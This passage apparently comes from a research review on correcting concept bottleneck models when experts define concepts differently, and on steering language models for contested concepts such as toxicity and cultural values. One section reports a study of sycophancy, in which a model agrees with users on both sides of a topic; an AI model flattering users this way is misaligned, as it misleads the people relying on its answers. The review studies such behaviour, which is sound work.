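The undecided reader's 0.5 has no effect only because the model had already predicted 0.5. If the model had predicted a margin of 0.9, the probability would have started at 79%, and entering 0.5 would have lowered it to 62%. That is reasonable if the reader has looked closely and finds the edge ambiguous, but a reader who has no opinion should leave the prediction unchanged.

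### Testing with an expert who is never wrong

Researchers usually test overrides without clinicians. They replace the model's prediction with the label stored with each test case, as *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes. This assumes an expert who always agrees with the dataset.

*NeRD* (2026) reports a "clinician intervention" experiment on Derm7pt, the skin lesion collection with seven checklist criteria. The model writes out its reasoning, the researchers replace wrong statements about concepts with the stored annotations, and the model makes a new diagnosis. Accuracy rose from 80.76% to 85.82% after the researchers corrected 73 cases, with an average of 2.26 corrections per case. They corrected only cases where the diagnosis was wrong and at least one concept disagreed with its label. Selecting those cases required knowing which diagnoses were wrong, and a clinician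 who relied on the model wouldn't know that.

Ma and Gilhuijs (2026), in *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, ran a similar test on three kinds of cancer image. Only a tenth of the training patients had individual concept labels. When a predicted concept fell on the wrong side of its threshold, the researchers replaced it with the stored label. They measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one:

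| Lesion | AUC with predicted concepts | AUC with corrected concepts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast masses | 0.825 | 0.836 | 0.011 |
| Breast calcifications | 0.767 | 0.801 | 0.034 |
| Lung nodules | 0.764 | 0.903 | 0.139 |

Ma and Gilhuijs call this an oracle analysis because it assumes someone knows which predictions are wrong. It also assumes that the stored label is the right correction, which is doubtful for the lung nodules. Those labels come from ratings by the LIDC-IDRI radiologists, and spiculation counts as present if the median rating is at least 3. Ratings of 2, 2, 4 and 4 have a median of 3, so the label is "present". Ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 5 have a median of 2.5, so the label is "absent". In both cases, two of the four radiologists rated spiculation at 3 or higher, so the simulated expert's correction contradicts half the panel.

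The large gain for nodules may also be partly due to how Ma and Gilhuijs defined malignancy. They counted a nodule as malignant if the radiologists' median malignancy rating was above 3. The corrected concepts and the answer therefore came from the same radiologists, and a radiologist who sees spikes will tend to rate the nodule as more suspicious. Part of the 0.139 gain probably measures how well radiologists' descriptions predict their own opinions.

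Tushar, Adamo and Rubin (2026), in *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks*, also used median ratings. They built two models, each of which predicts eight concepts for a lung nodule and adds up contributions from those concepts and the nodule's size. To test editing, they moved one concept at a time from its 10th percentile to its 90th and recorded the average change in predicted risk. Lobulation raised the risk by 4 percentage points in one model and 7 in the other, and spiculation raised it by 3 in both. Margin was among the characteristics the LIDC-IDRI radiologists disagreed about most, but changing it made almost no difference, so two radiologists could correct it differently without much effect on the predicted risk.

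However, no radiologist made those edits. The malignancy part of each model learned from predicted concept scores, which tracked the radiologists' ratings weakly. The spiculation scores explained only 8% of the variation in ratings in one model and 17% in the other. A radiologist who entered an actual rating would therefore give the model a number that meant something rather different from the scores it learned from. The concepts also added little to the diagnosis. On patients from another hospital, the two models had AUCs of 0.72 and 0.73, while nodule size alone reached 0.73.

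### Experts who are unsure

In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when the person correcting such a model is unsure. To their knowledge, they were the first to do so. They began with simulations. In one, the model had to add up ten handwritten digits, each a zero or a one, and the concepts were the digits themselves. A setting δ, between 0 and 1, controlled how unsure the simulated person could be. For a digit that was really a one, the person entered a random number between 1 − δ and 1, and for a zero, a random number between 0 and δ. The researchers also blended each digit with its opposite to a matching degree, so that the doubt came from the image.

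Corrections helped much less when the simulated person was even slightly unsure, and the drop was particularly sharp at δ = 0.6. At that setting, the person's entry for a concept labelled 1 can be anywhere between 0.4 and 1, so a sixth of the entries fall below 0.5, on the wrong side. None do at δ = 0.4, so the larger settings combine doubt with error. Doubt also reduced the benefit of corrections on chest X-rays, where the model had to recognise scans with no abnormal finding.

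Training on uncertain concept labels repaired part of the damage, even when the level of uncertainty in training differed from the level in use. Too much uncertainty in training made the models worse.

The researchers then used labels from real people, the original CUB annotators, who had marked their bird labels as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". A model can't use "probably" until it is converted into a number, and the choice of number sometimes changed the results dramatically. It also mattered which options the doubt covered. An annotator who marks a beak as "probably" dagger-shaped may think it could be pointed but be certain that it isn't rounded. Spreading the doubt over every possible shape made corrections considerably less useful.

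To avoid such guesswork, Collins and colleagues collected a new set of labels, CUB-S. They recruited 89 people online, and each labelled 28 groups of concepts, such as wing colour or beak shape, for two birds. For each group, they picked the plausible options and dragged bars to show how likely each was, which gave 4,984 sets of probabilities. About half the images were ones the models usually got wrong.

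The models handled these answers poorly. Some entries changed a wrong species prediction to the right one and others did the reverse, even when the researchers chose the available concept that would help most. Training on the older uncertain labels only partly fixed this. Most participants' confidence was reasonably accurate, though a few were far off. On average, participants gave unlikely options too little probability and likely ones too much. Many answers were exactly 50, where the bars started, so a 50 might mean that the participant was unsure or just hadn't moved the bar.

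These participants were not bird experts, and the researchers judged their accuracy against the average label for the species. Someone who correctly reported an unusual feature of the bird in the photograph would have looked badly calibrated. The study also covers only cases where people are unsure of their labels. The two readers of the lung nodule are both sure, so training on uncertain labels would not resolve their disagreement.

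### Experts who make mistakes

Later researchers have looked at people who are confident but wrong. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, used artificial pictures of robots that belong to one of two types, depending on their body parts. Because they wrote the rule themselves, they knew every correct label. They compared a perfect expert with a simulated one who was right 80% of the time on every concept, and with a language model that was also right about 80% of the time overall. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary bottleneck model:

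| Uncertain concepts corrected per robot | Perfect expert | 80% expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Up to 1 | 91.8% | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Up to 3 | 91.8% | 86.6% | 83.5% |
| All | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |

With the fallible expert, correcting one concept worked better than correcting all of them. The first correction goes to the concept most likely to change the answer. Later corrections probably overwrite more predictions that were already right.

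The language model did worse than the simulated expert because its mistakes were concentrated on the concept that most often needed correction, whether the robot has knees. Across two sets of concepts, the bottleneck model got 42% of the possible gain with the expert and 11% with the language model. When the researchers swapped only the two sources' answers about knees, the gains swapped too. Similarly, a clinician with an unusual definition of one concept enters values that match the stored labels on most concepts but repeatedly differ on that one, so overall agreement could be high despite a serious problem.

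Making a model easier to correct also makes wrong corrections more harmful. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025), models whose answers depended more strongly on their concept values gained more from correct entries and lost more from incorrect ones.

Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a model to decide for itself when to ask a person about a concept. Their training objective charges 1 for each mistake by the model. Asking a person costs a fee λ, plus 1 if the person's answer differs from the stored label. The model should therefore ask when

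P(model wrong) > λ + P(person wrong)

If the penalty for asking is 0.05 and the model is wrong 20% of the time, it should ask a radiologist who disagrees with the stored label in 10% of cases, but not one who disagrees in 30%. If the second radiologist disagrees only because they use a different definition, the model learns to stop asking someone who has made no mistakes. On CUB, the researchers used the annotators' recorded confidence to simulate people who make mistakes. Asking these simulated people about concepts was no better than asking them only about the species.

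Another line of work lets one correction change other concepts. *TRACE* (2026), a model that tracks how a brain cancer responds to treatment, uses linked concepts such as a tumour measurement, the percentage change since the last scan, and whether that change passes a threshold. Correcting more than two concepts chosen at random made the model perform worse than correcting none, because the corrected values contradicted the rest. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) adds a small network that updates the other concepts after each correction. This cut the number of corrections needed to reach a given accuracy by more than 70% in some tests.

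The network keeps the person's entry fixed as the true value, so even a disputed entry changes the scores of other concepts. Suppose spiculated nodules in the training data are usually irregular, and the network moves the shape score to 0.7 when a reader enters a margin of 1 and to 0.3 when a reader enters 0. The broad reader's answer then rises from 82% to 85% and the strict reader's falls from 38% to 33%, although neither reader entered a shape score.

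### Right by the reader's definition, wrong for the model

An entry can make the answer worse even if the reader applies a sensible definition without error. Take 100 nodules with a shape score of 0.5, and suppose the training labels followed the strict definition:

| Margin | Nodules | Share malignant | Strict label | Broad label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked spikes | 20 | 82% | 1 | 1 |
| A few short spikes | 20 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
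| Smooth | 60 | 34% | 0 | 0 |

The 80 nodules with a strict label of 0 have an average malignancy risk of 38%, so the model's predictions of 82% and 38% are correct for the two strict labels. The nodule in the example has a few short spikes, and its real risk is 50%. Without an override, the model predicts 62%, 12 points too high. The broad reader enters 1 because the nodule is spiculated by the broad definition, but in the model a 1 means "marked spikes", so the prediction rises to 82%, 32 points too high.

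For the same entry, a model trained on the broad labels would predict a 66% chance of malignancy, because the 40 nodules with a broad label of 1 are malignant 66% of the time. Its weight for margin would be about 1.3 instead of 2. The same judgement by the reader harms the prediction half as much when the model is trained on labels that use the reader's definition.

The strict reader's entry is also off, giving 38%, which is 12 points too low. The original model would give exactly 50% if someone entered 0.25, but neither reader has a reason to choose that number. When the disputed cases have an intermediate risk, the concept needs a graded scale or a separate category for short spikes.

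Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found the same problem in CUB. Most photographs of black terns show black underparts, but some show white ones, and the majority-vote labels mark them all as black. Correctly entering "white" for a tern with white underparts can push the model towards the wrong species, while entering "black" gives the right one. Shin and colleagues worry that a model that predicts occupations from photographs, with race as a concept, might recognise an Asian doctor only if someone entered the wrong race.

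The interface should therefore show the definition used for the training labels where the clinician enters the correction, preferably with example images from either side of the boundary. A reader who defines "spiculated" more broadly can then see that the labels required marked spikes, and can enter 0 for this nodule without giving up their own definition. If they think the training definition misses cancers, they can report that separately, and the team can check it against biopsy results.

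### Practical choices

An interface could let experts enter probabilities as well as yes or no. In *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning*, Huy, Tran and colleagues (2025) let doctors reject a concept, which sets its scores to zero, but not enter a value, because they thought asking for a suitable one would be too great a burden. Doctors can also draw boxes to direct the model's attention, but they can't say how unsure they are. This design favours narrow definitions, because a strict reader can remove "spiculated" when the model predicts it, but a broad reader has no equally direct way to add it.

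Clinicians also need a way to record doubt separately from "absent". Shin and colleagues took bird photographs in which the model had predicted every concept correctly, then followed a common practice of entering zero for any feature the annotator was unsure about, such as a hidden wing. The error rate rose to more than seven times its original level. In the chest X-ray data, Collins and colleagues got better results from corrections when they gave labels marked "uncertain" a value above zero. A clinician should be able to enter a probability or choose "can't tell", which would leave the model's prediction in place. The slider should have no starting value, so that nobody records 50% by accident.

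Asking a second reader about every concept would take too long. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that in an emergency room, people can check only a few. Starting with the most uncertain concepts helps, as it did in Park and colleagues' experiments. Shin and colleagues halved the error on CUB with 12 such corrections, whereas random corrections took 43. But the model is equally unsure about the nodule's margin and shape. Another of Shin and colleagues' scores measures how far the answer would move if the concept were 1 or 0, weighting each possibility by the model's probability for it. Margin scores 0.106 and shape 0.029, so the second reader checks margin first.

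That score can miss disputes, because a model that is confident the margin is smooth gives almost no weight to the other possibility, even if half the department would call it spiculated. A better way to decide when to call a second reader would be to multiply the swing in the answer by how often readers disagree about the concept. The swing is 44 percentage points for margin and 23 for shape. If readers dispute 15% of margins and 40% of shapes, the products are 6.6 and 9.2, so the second reader should check shape first.

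A second reader is most useful for catching oversights. If the two readers define the concept differently, the clinic gets two answers, and it may be more honest to show both. The screen could show a risk of 38% if the margin counts as smooth and 82% if it counts as spiculated. When both answers fall on the same side of the biopsy threshold, nobody needs to settle the dispute for this patient. If shape is also disputed, setting both concepts low and then both high gives a linear model's full range, here 27% to 88%. Clinicians should enter their judgement before they see these figures, or they may choose the value that leads to the answer they expected.

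Finally, the system should record who overrode which concept, the values before and after, the definition on display, and the answer under each value. The original CUB data didn't identify the annotators, and Collins and colleagues could compare individuals' calibration only because CUB-S did. If the record includes names, a hospital could notice that one radiologist nearly always moves margin upwards and another moves it downwards. That would be a reason to have both rate the same nodules, since the difference may arise only because they see different patients or override only the predictions that surprise them. The record matters even more if the developers later reuse overrides as training labels, as some methods do. Without names and definitions, the next version of the model would learn from a mixture of the broad and strict readers' entries, weighted by how often each reader overrode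 a prediction.

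## Steering a language model on a contested concept

A clinician who overrides a concept looks at the scan first, but a steering vector has to encode the right definition of the concept before anyone sees the text. The developer often starts with a word or a sentence, and other language models fill in the rest of the definition.

### Models that write and grade the examples

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests whether a tool that describes a model's activations in words can detect an injected concept. For each of 58 concepts, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 64 pairs of passages, from which the researchers computed a steering vector. They added the vector to a smaller model's activations, and Claude Sonnet judged whether the tool's description mentioned the concept. The researchers gave Sonnet the concept as a single word and told it to count synonyms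 and close variants.

That is enough for an undisputed concept such as xylophones, though the researchers dropped xylophones because the vector didn't make the model talk about them. For a word like "toxic", the same procedure would mean that Opus determines what toxic text looks like and Sonnet determines whether the steering worked. Because both models come from Anthropic, their standards for toxicity may be closer to each other than to those of the people who use the steered model.

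People can check model-written examples if they take some care. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) steers models along two scales from the World Values Survey, an international poll about beliefs. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, the other from concern with survival to self-expression. Gemini 2.5 Flash turned survey questions into everyday dilemmas with two possible answers, and the researchers selected 600. A reviewer from India, a reviewer from Vietnam and a language model checked 300 of the 600, and 296 passed by majority vote.

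The team also had 65 Vietnamese people answer both the survey questions and the matching dilemmas. The two sets of answers had a statistically reliable link for only six of the ten survey topics. The small sample may have missed some real links, but one dilemma suggests how a person's two answers could differ. The dilemma, meant to measure how important religion is to someone, is whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. A devout member of a minority religion might support the change to get their own holy days off, and that answer would count as secular.

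### What different annotators call toxic

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) asked 641 people in the United States how offensive and how racist they found 15 online posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five used African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swear words. The participants also answered questions about their beliefs. The table shows how strongly some of these beliefs correlated with the ratings, and a dash means the correlation was not statistically significant.

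| Annotator's beliefs | Anti-Black posts rated racist | African American English rated racist | Swearing rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |

Squaring the correlations shows that racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in how racist people found the anti-Black posts, but less than 1% for the posts in African American English. The link between politics and ratings of the dialect was clearer in a second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts. Conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist.

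Annotators' race mattered less than their beliefs. On average, Black annotators rated the offensiveness of the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5, and white annotators rated it 3.59. The two groups did not differ significantly in how offensive they found African American English.

Suppose a developer built one toxicity direction from the labels of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and another from the labels of those who scored low. The first group would label more of the anti-Black posts harmless. Subtracting the first direction would therefore do less to steer the model away from racist text, and might push it slightly away from African American English. An operator who knew only the name "toxicity" couldn't tell which direction they had.

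Sap and colleagues wanted personal reactions, so they gave no definition. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues gave all their raters the same definition, which counts a comment as toxic if it is so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that people would probably quit the discussion. Raters also had to get at least 75% of the screening questions right, and saw an explanation for each mistake. One pool of raters identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and a control pool as neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments on a four-point scale.

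The average ratings of the African American and control pools differed by at least one point on 12.4% of comments, and those of the LGBTQ and control pools on 12.5%. Some of these differences are due to chance. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the average ratings of two groups of five people from the same pool would differ by at least one point on more than a tenth of comments.

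The odds that each pool would apply a label are better evidence of a lasting difference. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 4% lower than the LGBTQ pool's and not significantly different from the African American pool's. For threats, the control pool's odds were 18% lower than the LGBTQ pool's and 29% lower than the African American pool's. For insults, they were 7% lower than the LGBTQ pool's but 7% higher than the African American pool's. So no pool was the strictest on all three labels.

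This pattern matters for steering because a difference of means averages over all the examples. If each pool calls some comments toxic that the other accepts, and does so equally often, the two pools' directions may be nearly the same. They will differ only if the comments that one pool adds share something that the other pool's additions lack. About 71% of the comments with large disagreements mentioned an identity group, compared with 49% of those with none, so a team should compare the two pools' directions built from comments about identity as well as from the whole collection.

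Anyone could run this comparison because Goyal and colleagues published all 382,500 individual annotations. Each pool has more than enough examples to estimate a stable direction.

### Looking for a toxicity direction

Agreed labels don't guarantee a usable direction. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) describe a failed attempt to find one with ToxiGen, a collection of 274,000 toxic and harmless phrases about minority groups. They computed one direction as a difference of means and another by comparing the activations of a model that writes toxic text with those of a model that doesn't. When they ablated the first direction while a model was running, the model no longer refused outright but still didn't write toxic text. Ablating the second made the output unintelligible.

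The researchers hoped that ablation would make the model produce toxic text, so they looked for whatever suppresses toxicity. The difference of means seems to have captured part of the model's tendency to refuse. That would be an easy mistake, since models learn to refuse many of the things people label toxic.

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, found a similar mixture in a direction for "unsafe" answers. They matched each activation from an unsafe answer with the most similar one from a safe answer and subtracted the two. They then trained a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each difference from a few reusable components. Some components concerned refusal, and removing them from the direction changed how the steered model behaved. A language model named the components by comparing steered and unsteered answers, so the label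 "refusal" is one model's interpretation.

Yu and colleagues describe their attempt in one paragraph of an appendix, with no figures, and show only that two ways of steering failed. Other researchers have reduced toxicity by steering. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes a method that lowered toxicity by up to 8.2-fold in one model and up to 8.1-fold in another.

A trained classifier and language-model judges measured that reduction, so it covers only what they flag. Sap and colleagues checked whose views were closest to the scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. The difference was borderline significant, and the steering study used a different classifier. But a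 vector tuned against any such grader could score very well without changing the text that the grader misses.

### Sycophancy and ordinary agreement

Sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, raises a different problem because the examples may fail to capture a definition that people share. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) tested Llama 3 8B on 25 topics by giving it opposite opinions in separate conversations. The model seems to have had a stable preference for books over films, since it agreed 90% of the time that books are better and rejected the opposite view about as often. Its agreement with the first opinion alone would have looked sycophantic. Buchan classed the model's responses as sycophantic on seven topics, including cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee, where it agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time.

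The steering vector was the average activation before the model disagreed minus the average before it agreed. Adding it reduced agreement on the sycophantic topics, which started at 93%, by about 89% of that starting rate. Agreement fell by 14% on factual statements with a similar starting rate and by 20% across all the correct factual statements, so the steered model became less likely to confirm that the Earth is round or that the moon landing happened.

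The vector affected the model's sycophancy much more than its answers about facts, but people who want a less sycophantic model don't want it to doubt facts such as the moon landing. This side effect probably occurred because the examples contrasted agreement with disagreement, and confirming a fact is also agreement.

Suppose one neuron responds to agreement and another to deference towards the user. Sycophantic agreement has activations (1, 1), factual agreement (1, 0) and disagreement (0, 0). If the agreeing examples contain equal numbers of both kinds, subtracting their average from disagreement gives the steering vector (−1, −0.5). Adding this vector to factual agreement gives (0, −0.5), which removes the agreement. Subtracting sycophantic agreement from factual agreement gives a different steering vector, (0, −1), which removes deference without changing agreement. Buchan found that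 the two kinds of agreement occupied largely separate regions of the model's activations, so this second vector is worth trying, although a real model may not separate agreement and deference so cleanly.

People could also object to the definition of sycophancy. The model's instructions were to act as a friend in a casual conversation and to give an opinion rather than a balanced analysis. Some would call it polite to agree with a friend that tea is better than coffee, and would count only agreement with false or harmful claims as sycophancy. On the clear factual topics, the model rejected the false statements at least 94% of the time before any steering.

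Changing the prompt worked better than steering here. Agreement on the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5% when Buchan asked the same questions without the friendly persona, and to 2% when the prompt asked for an expert's honest assessment. Combining the neutral prompt with the vector at half strength reduced agreement with correct facts from 100% to 70%. These results come from one model. The vector had much less effect on another, Mistral 7B, where agreement on sycophantic topics fell from 96% to 85%.

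### Missed hazards in clinical triage

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering could correct a model on medical cases whose labels experts had already agreed on. The model had to recognise which of 400 short patient cases contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. A physician wrote half of the cases, and the rest were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians labelled each case independently and settled their disagreements by consensus, which gave 144 hazardous and 256 harmless cases.

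The first model, Steerling-8B, is a language model with a concept bottleneck of 33,732 medical concepts. For each case, the researchers chose the 20 concepts most closely associated with that type of hazard and overwrote their values. They reported results for the physician-written half of the cases, where the unmodified model had detected 47 of 132 hazards.

The second model, Qwen 2.5 7B, has no bottleneck. It detected 65 of the 144 hazards and missed 79. The researchers computed a steering vector by subtracting the average activation for missed hazards from the average for detected ones.

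| Correction | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost | Hazards detected afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Steerling-8B** | | | 47 of 132 before |
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 39 |
| Hazard concepts set to high values | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | 42 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | 44 |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | | | 65 of 144 before |
| Steering vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 65 |
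| Random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 65 |
| Steering vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | 80 |

Steerling detected fewer hazards after each of the three changes. The setting Basu and colleagues list as best for hazard concepts switched those concepts off, which should have made hazards harder to detect. It did no better than switching off random concepts. Basu and colleagues point out that 99.92% of the concept values were below 0.01 to begin with, so the concept layer contributed very little to the answers.

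Many of Steerling's answers may have changed because of random sampling rather than the concepts. The researchers sampled its baseline answers randomly, so the model could have answered some cases differently on a second run. If it had redrawn every answer with the same 36% chance of detecting a hazard, it would have corrected about 30 of the 85 missed hazards and lost about 30 of the 47 detected ones, which is close to the result with random concepts. A second run without any intervention would show how much of the change was due to sampling.

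The strong steering vector raised the number of hazards Qwen detected from 65 to 80, although it left 60 of the original 79 misses uncorrected. The team ran out of computing time before it could test a random vector at the same strength. At half that strength, a random vector corrected 3 misses and lost 9 hazards Qwen had detected, while the steering vector had a net gain of 10, so the improvement is probably real. But a vector that made the model more likely to flag a hazard in every case would also catch more hazards, so a clinic would need to know how many of the 256 harmless cases the steering vector turned into false alarms.

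Another method, steering with a sparse autoencoder, had no effect on Qwen. The autoencoder produced 3,695 components associated with hazards, but setting the top 20 to their average values from detected cases neither corrected any missed hazards nor lost any detected ones. Doubling those values made no difference.

The study's results are less certain because it counted hazards with a program that searched each answer for words associated with emergencies and urgency. A refined version of the program raised Qwen's baseline detection rate from 45% to 73%, or about 40 more hazards, apparently because the model had given suitable warnings in other words. The physicians' hazards also included 37 cases about privacy or taking prescriptions as directed, where a good answer might not sound urgent. So although the physicians agreed on what a hazard was, the program used a narrower definition.

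Basu and colleagues also trained a classifier on Qwen's activations. It ranked a random hazard above a random harmless case 98.2% of the time, and they concluded that the model had nearly perfect information about hazards but failed to use it. Differences in who wrote the cases may explain part of that score. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A classifier that could only tell the physician's writing from the patients' would score about 83%. The remaining gap suggests that the classifier also detected something about the hazards themselves, and scoring the physician-written cases and the real messages separately would show how much. Comparing 98.2% directly with the 45% detection rate is also misleading, because the 98.2% measures ranking and the detection rate depends on a fixed cut-off.

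Even with these doubts, the experiment suggests that disputed labels don't explain every failed correction. The physicians had reached consensus on all 400 cases, and most of the corrections still failed. Before a team chooses between two experts' definitions, it should test steering on the cases where the experts agree. If steering fails there, choosing a different definition won't help. Basu and colleagues suggest using the classifier to flag cases for human review instead of steering the model. For a disputed concept, a developer could train one classifier on each expert's labels and show the reviewer both results.

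### One published definition

When steering works on the agreed cases, the developer still has to choose a definition for the disputed ones. A forum that shows everyone the same comments needs one published standard of toxicity. A single standard also means that similar comments are treated alike, whoever is using the model.

For steering, the developer should also publish the example pairs and the judge's instructions, because the vector depends on the pairs and only indirectly on the written rule. Suppose the rule allows people to quote slurs for teaching. That exception has no effect on the vector unless at least one pair uses a quoted slur as its harmless example. Even then, the exception may not work, because the operator adds the same vector whether the text is a lesson about slurs or an insult.

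A written rule doesn't remove the annotators' influence either. Raters in Goyal and colleagues' study disagreed despite sharing a definition, although full guidelines brought much closer agreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. Sap and colleagues note that some datasets with detailed definitions still contain labels biased against African American English. They recommend that dataset creators report annotators' attitudes along with the labels. Knowing those attitudes would help users of a steering vector judge whose reading of the rule the vector reflects.

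Using a single definition mainly harms the people who reject it. If annotators from outside a community label its ordinary speech toxic, steering the model away from toxicity will make it less likely to write that way for anyone, including members of the community.

### A direction for each community

Using a separate direction for each community would avoid imposing one group's definition on another. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between steering a model towards one group's views and making its answers match the spread of views in a population. Separate directions serve the first purpose, but each one pushes every answer the same way, so it hides disagreement within its community.

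Published work on group-specific steering mostly concerns countries and their values. Language models contain information about countries. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026), a linear classifier used one model's activations to identify which of 22 countries a cultural statement came from, and scored 53.2%, compared with 4.5% for guessing. But results from Buchan and from Basu and colleagues show that steering can fail to use a distinction that a classifier finds in the activations.

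Dang and colleagues used the same value directions for every country and changed only the strength, which resembles giving two experts one concept direction with different thresholds. Their method moved models towards the survey results for Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam, though some models responded much more than others. Pushing a model along one value scale also moved it along the other. The two scales are correlated among people too, so the model may have learned a real pattern. But a community that wanted more secular answers without more emphasis on self-expression couldn't get them by this method.

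*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to make a language model match a country's moral preferences. It uses dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, such as the young or the old, and measures how far the model's preferences are from those of people in 20 countries. The paper's method, DISCA, describes four typical residents of a country to the model, one for each of three age groups and one for the country as a whole, and combines the resulting answers.

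| Method | Distance from people's preferences (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.454 |
| Prompt describing the country's values | 0.452 |
| Activation steering | 0.430 |
| Prompts describing six kinds of people | 0.364 |
| DISCA | 0.346 |

Activation steering did slightly better than no correction, but much worse than either method that used several descriptions of people. Only part of DISCA's gain depended on having the right country's profile. When Dao-Sy and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model the profile of the wrong country, the distance rose by only 0.001 to 0.003, about 1% to 3% of DISCA's gain on that model. With a larger model, the wrong profile removed about a quarter of the gain. Part of the improvement came from making the model's preferences less extreme, which brought them closer to people's in most countries.

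DISCA's central idea is to correct the model less when a country's residents disagree. If each description gives a noisy reading of one true national preference, the best share of the correction to apply is

share = d² / (d² + τ²/N)

where d is how far the model's answer is from the true preference, τ² is the variance among the descriptions, and N is their number. With d = 1 and four descriptions, the share is 0.8 when the variance is 1 and 0.5 when it is 4. The step in DISCA that follows this rule made almost no difference, and the results were slightly better without it.

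The formula also assumes that a single true preference exists. If half of a community considers friendly swearing toxic and the other half doesn't, steering at half strength gives both halves a correction that neither wants. The developer would do better to find out whether the community contains two groups with different preferences.

Sap and colleagues' results suggest that demographics would often be the wrong way to group annotators. Annotators' beliefs predicted their ratings much better than their race did, so separate toxicity directions for Black and white annotators could miss the main disagreement. Grouping people by how they label cases, as Göpfert and colleagues did with film fans, seems more promising.

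Communities also don't all have an equal claim to their own direction. Annotators with racist beliefs form a consistent group, and steering with a direction built from their labels would protect racist posts. Dao-Sy and colleagues warn that matching what a population reports doesn't show that its preference should govern a decision. A platform that offers separate directions therefore needs some rules that apply to everyone.

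### Leaving the concept to instructions

A developer can also steer the model with a written instruction instead of changing its activations. An instruction can include exceptions, and users can read it, dispute it and change it without computing a new vector. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the main ways of steering two language models. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning.

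Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute part of that result. On the same benchmark, they found that steering with carefully chosen and labelled components from a sparse autoencoder worked almost as well as a form of fine-tuning. This makes steering a stronger alternative than Wu and colleagues' results suggested, but someone has to choose and label the components, and if the concept is contested, this again raises the question of whose definition to use.

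Instructions have the same weakness if they are too short. A model told only "Don't be toxic" applies whatever definition it learned in training. Naming or describing a group isn't reliable either. In Dao-Sy and colleagues' test, a description of a country's values had almost no effect. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. Telling them to take the view of a demographic group had almost no statistically significant effect, and most matched the group's opinions better without the instruction. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) notes that models prompted this way often still fail to represent the group, and that fine-tuned models may represent it more consistently.

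These results are evidence against asking a model to imagine what a group thinks, but not against stating the group's rule in full, with examples of what it allows and forbids. Writing out the rule this way seems the best default for a contested concept on current evidence, because disputes over definitions usually concern exceptions and borderline cases, which are easier to write down than to encode in a vector.

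Steering is better suited to the parts of a concept that all sides accept. Goyal and colleagues' rater pools differed by a full point on at most 0.5% of comments when rating threats, compared with about 12% when rating toxicity. Threats were probably rare and were rated on a shorter scale, so the gap overstates how well the pools agreed about them. Even so, a platform could reasonably steer a model away from threats for everyone and let each community write its own instruction about swearing.

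## Checking a correction against each definition

Once a platform or hospital has chosen a definition, it still has to check whether the correction worked. Teams usually compare a single accuracy figure before and after the correction. If raters define the concept differently, that figure can rise while the model becomes less accurate by some raters' definitions.

Suppose three raters label 100 comments for toxicity and agree on 80 of them. On the other 20, the two raters with a broad definition label the comments toxic and the one with a strict definition does not.

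| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 80 undisputed comments | 70 | 72 |
| "Yes" to the 20 disputed comments | 8 | 18 |
| Agreement with the majority | 78 | 90 |
| Agreement with the strict rater | 82 | 74 |

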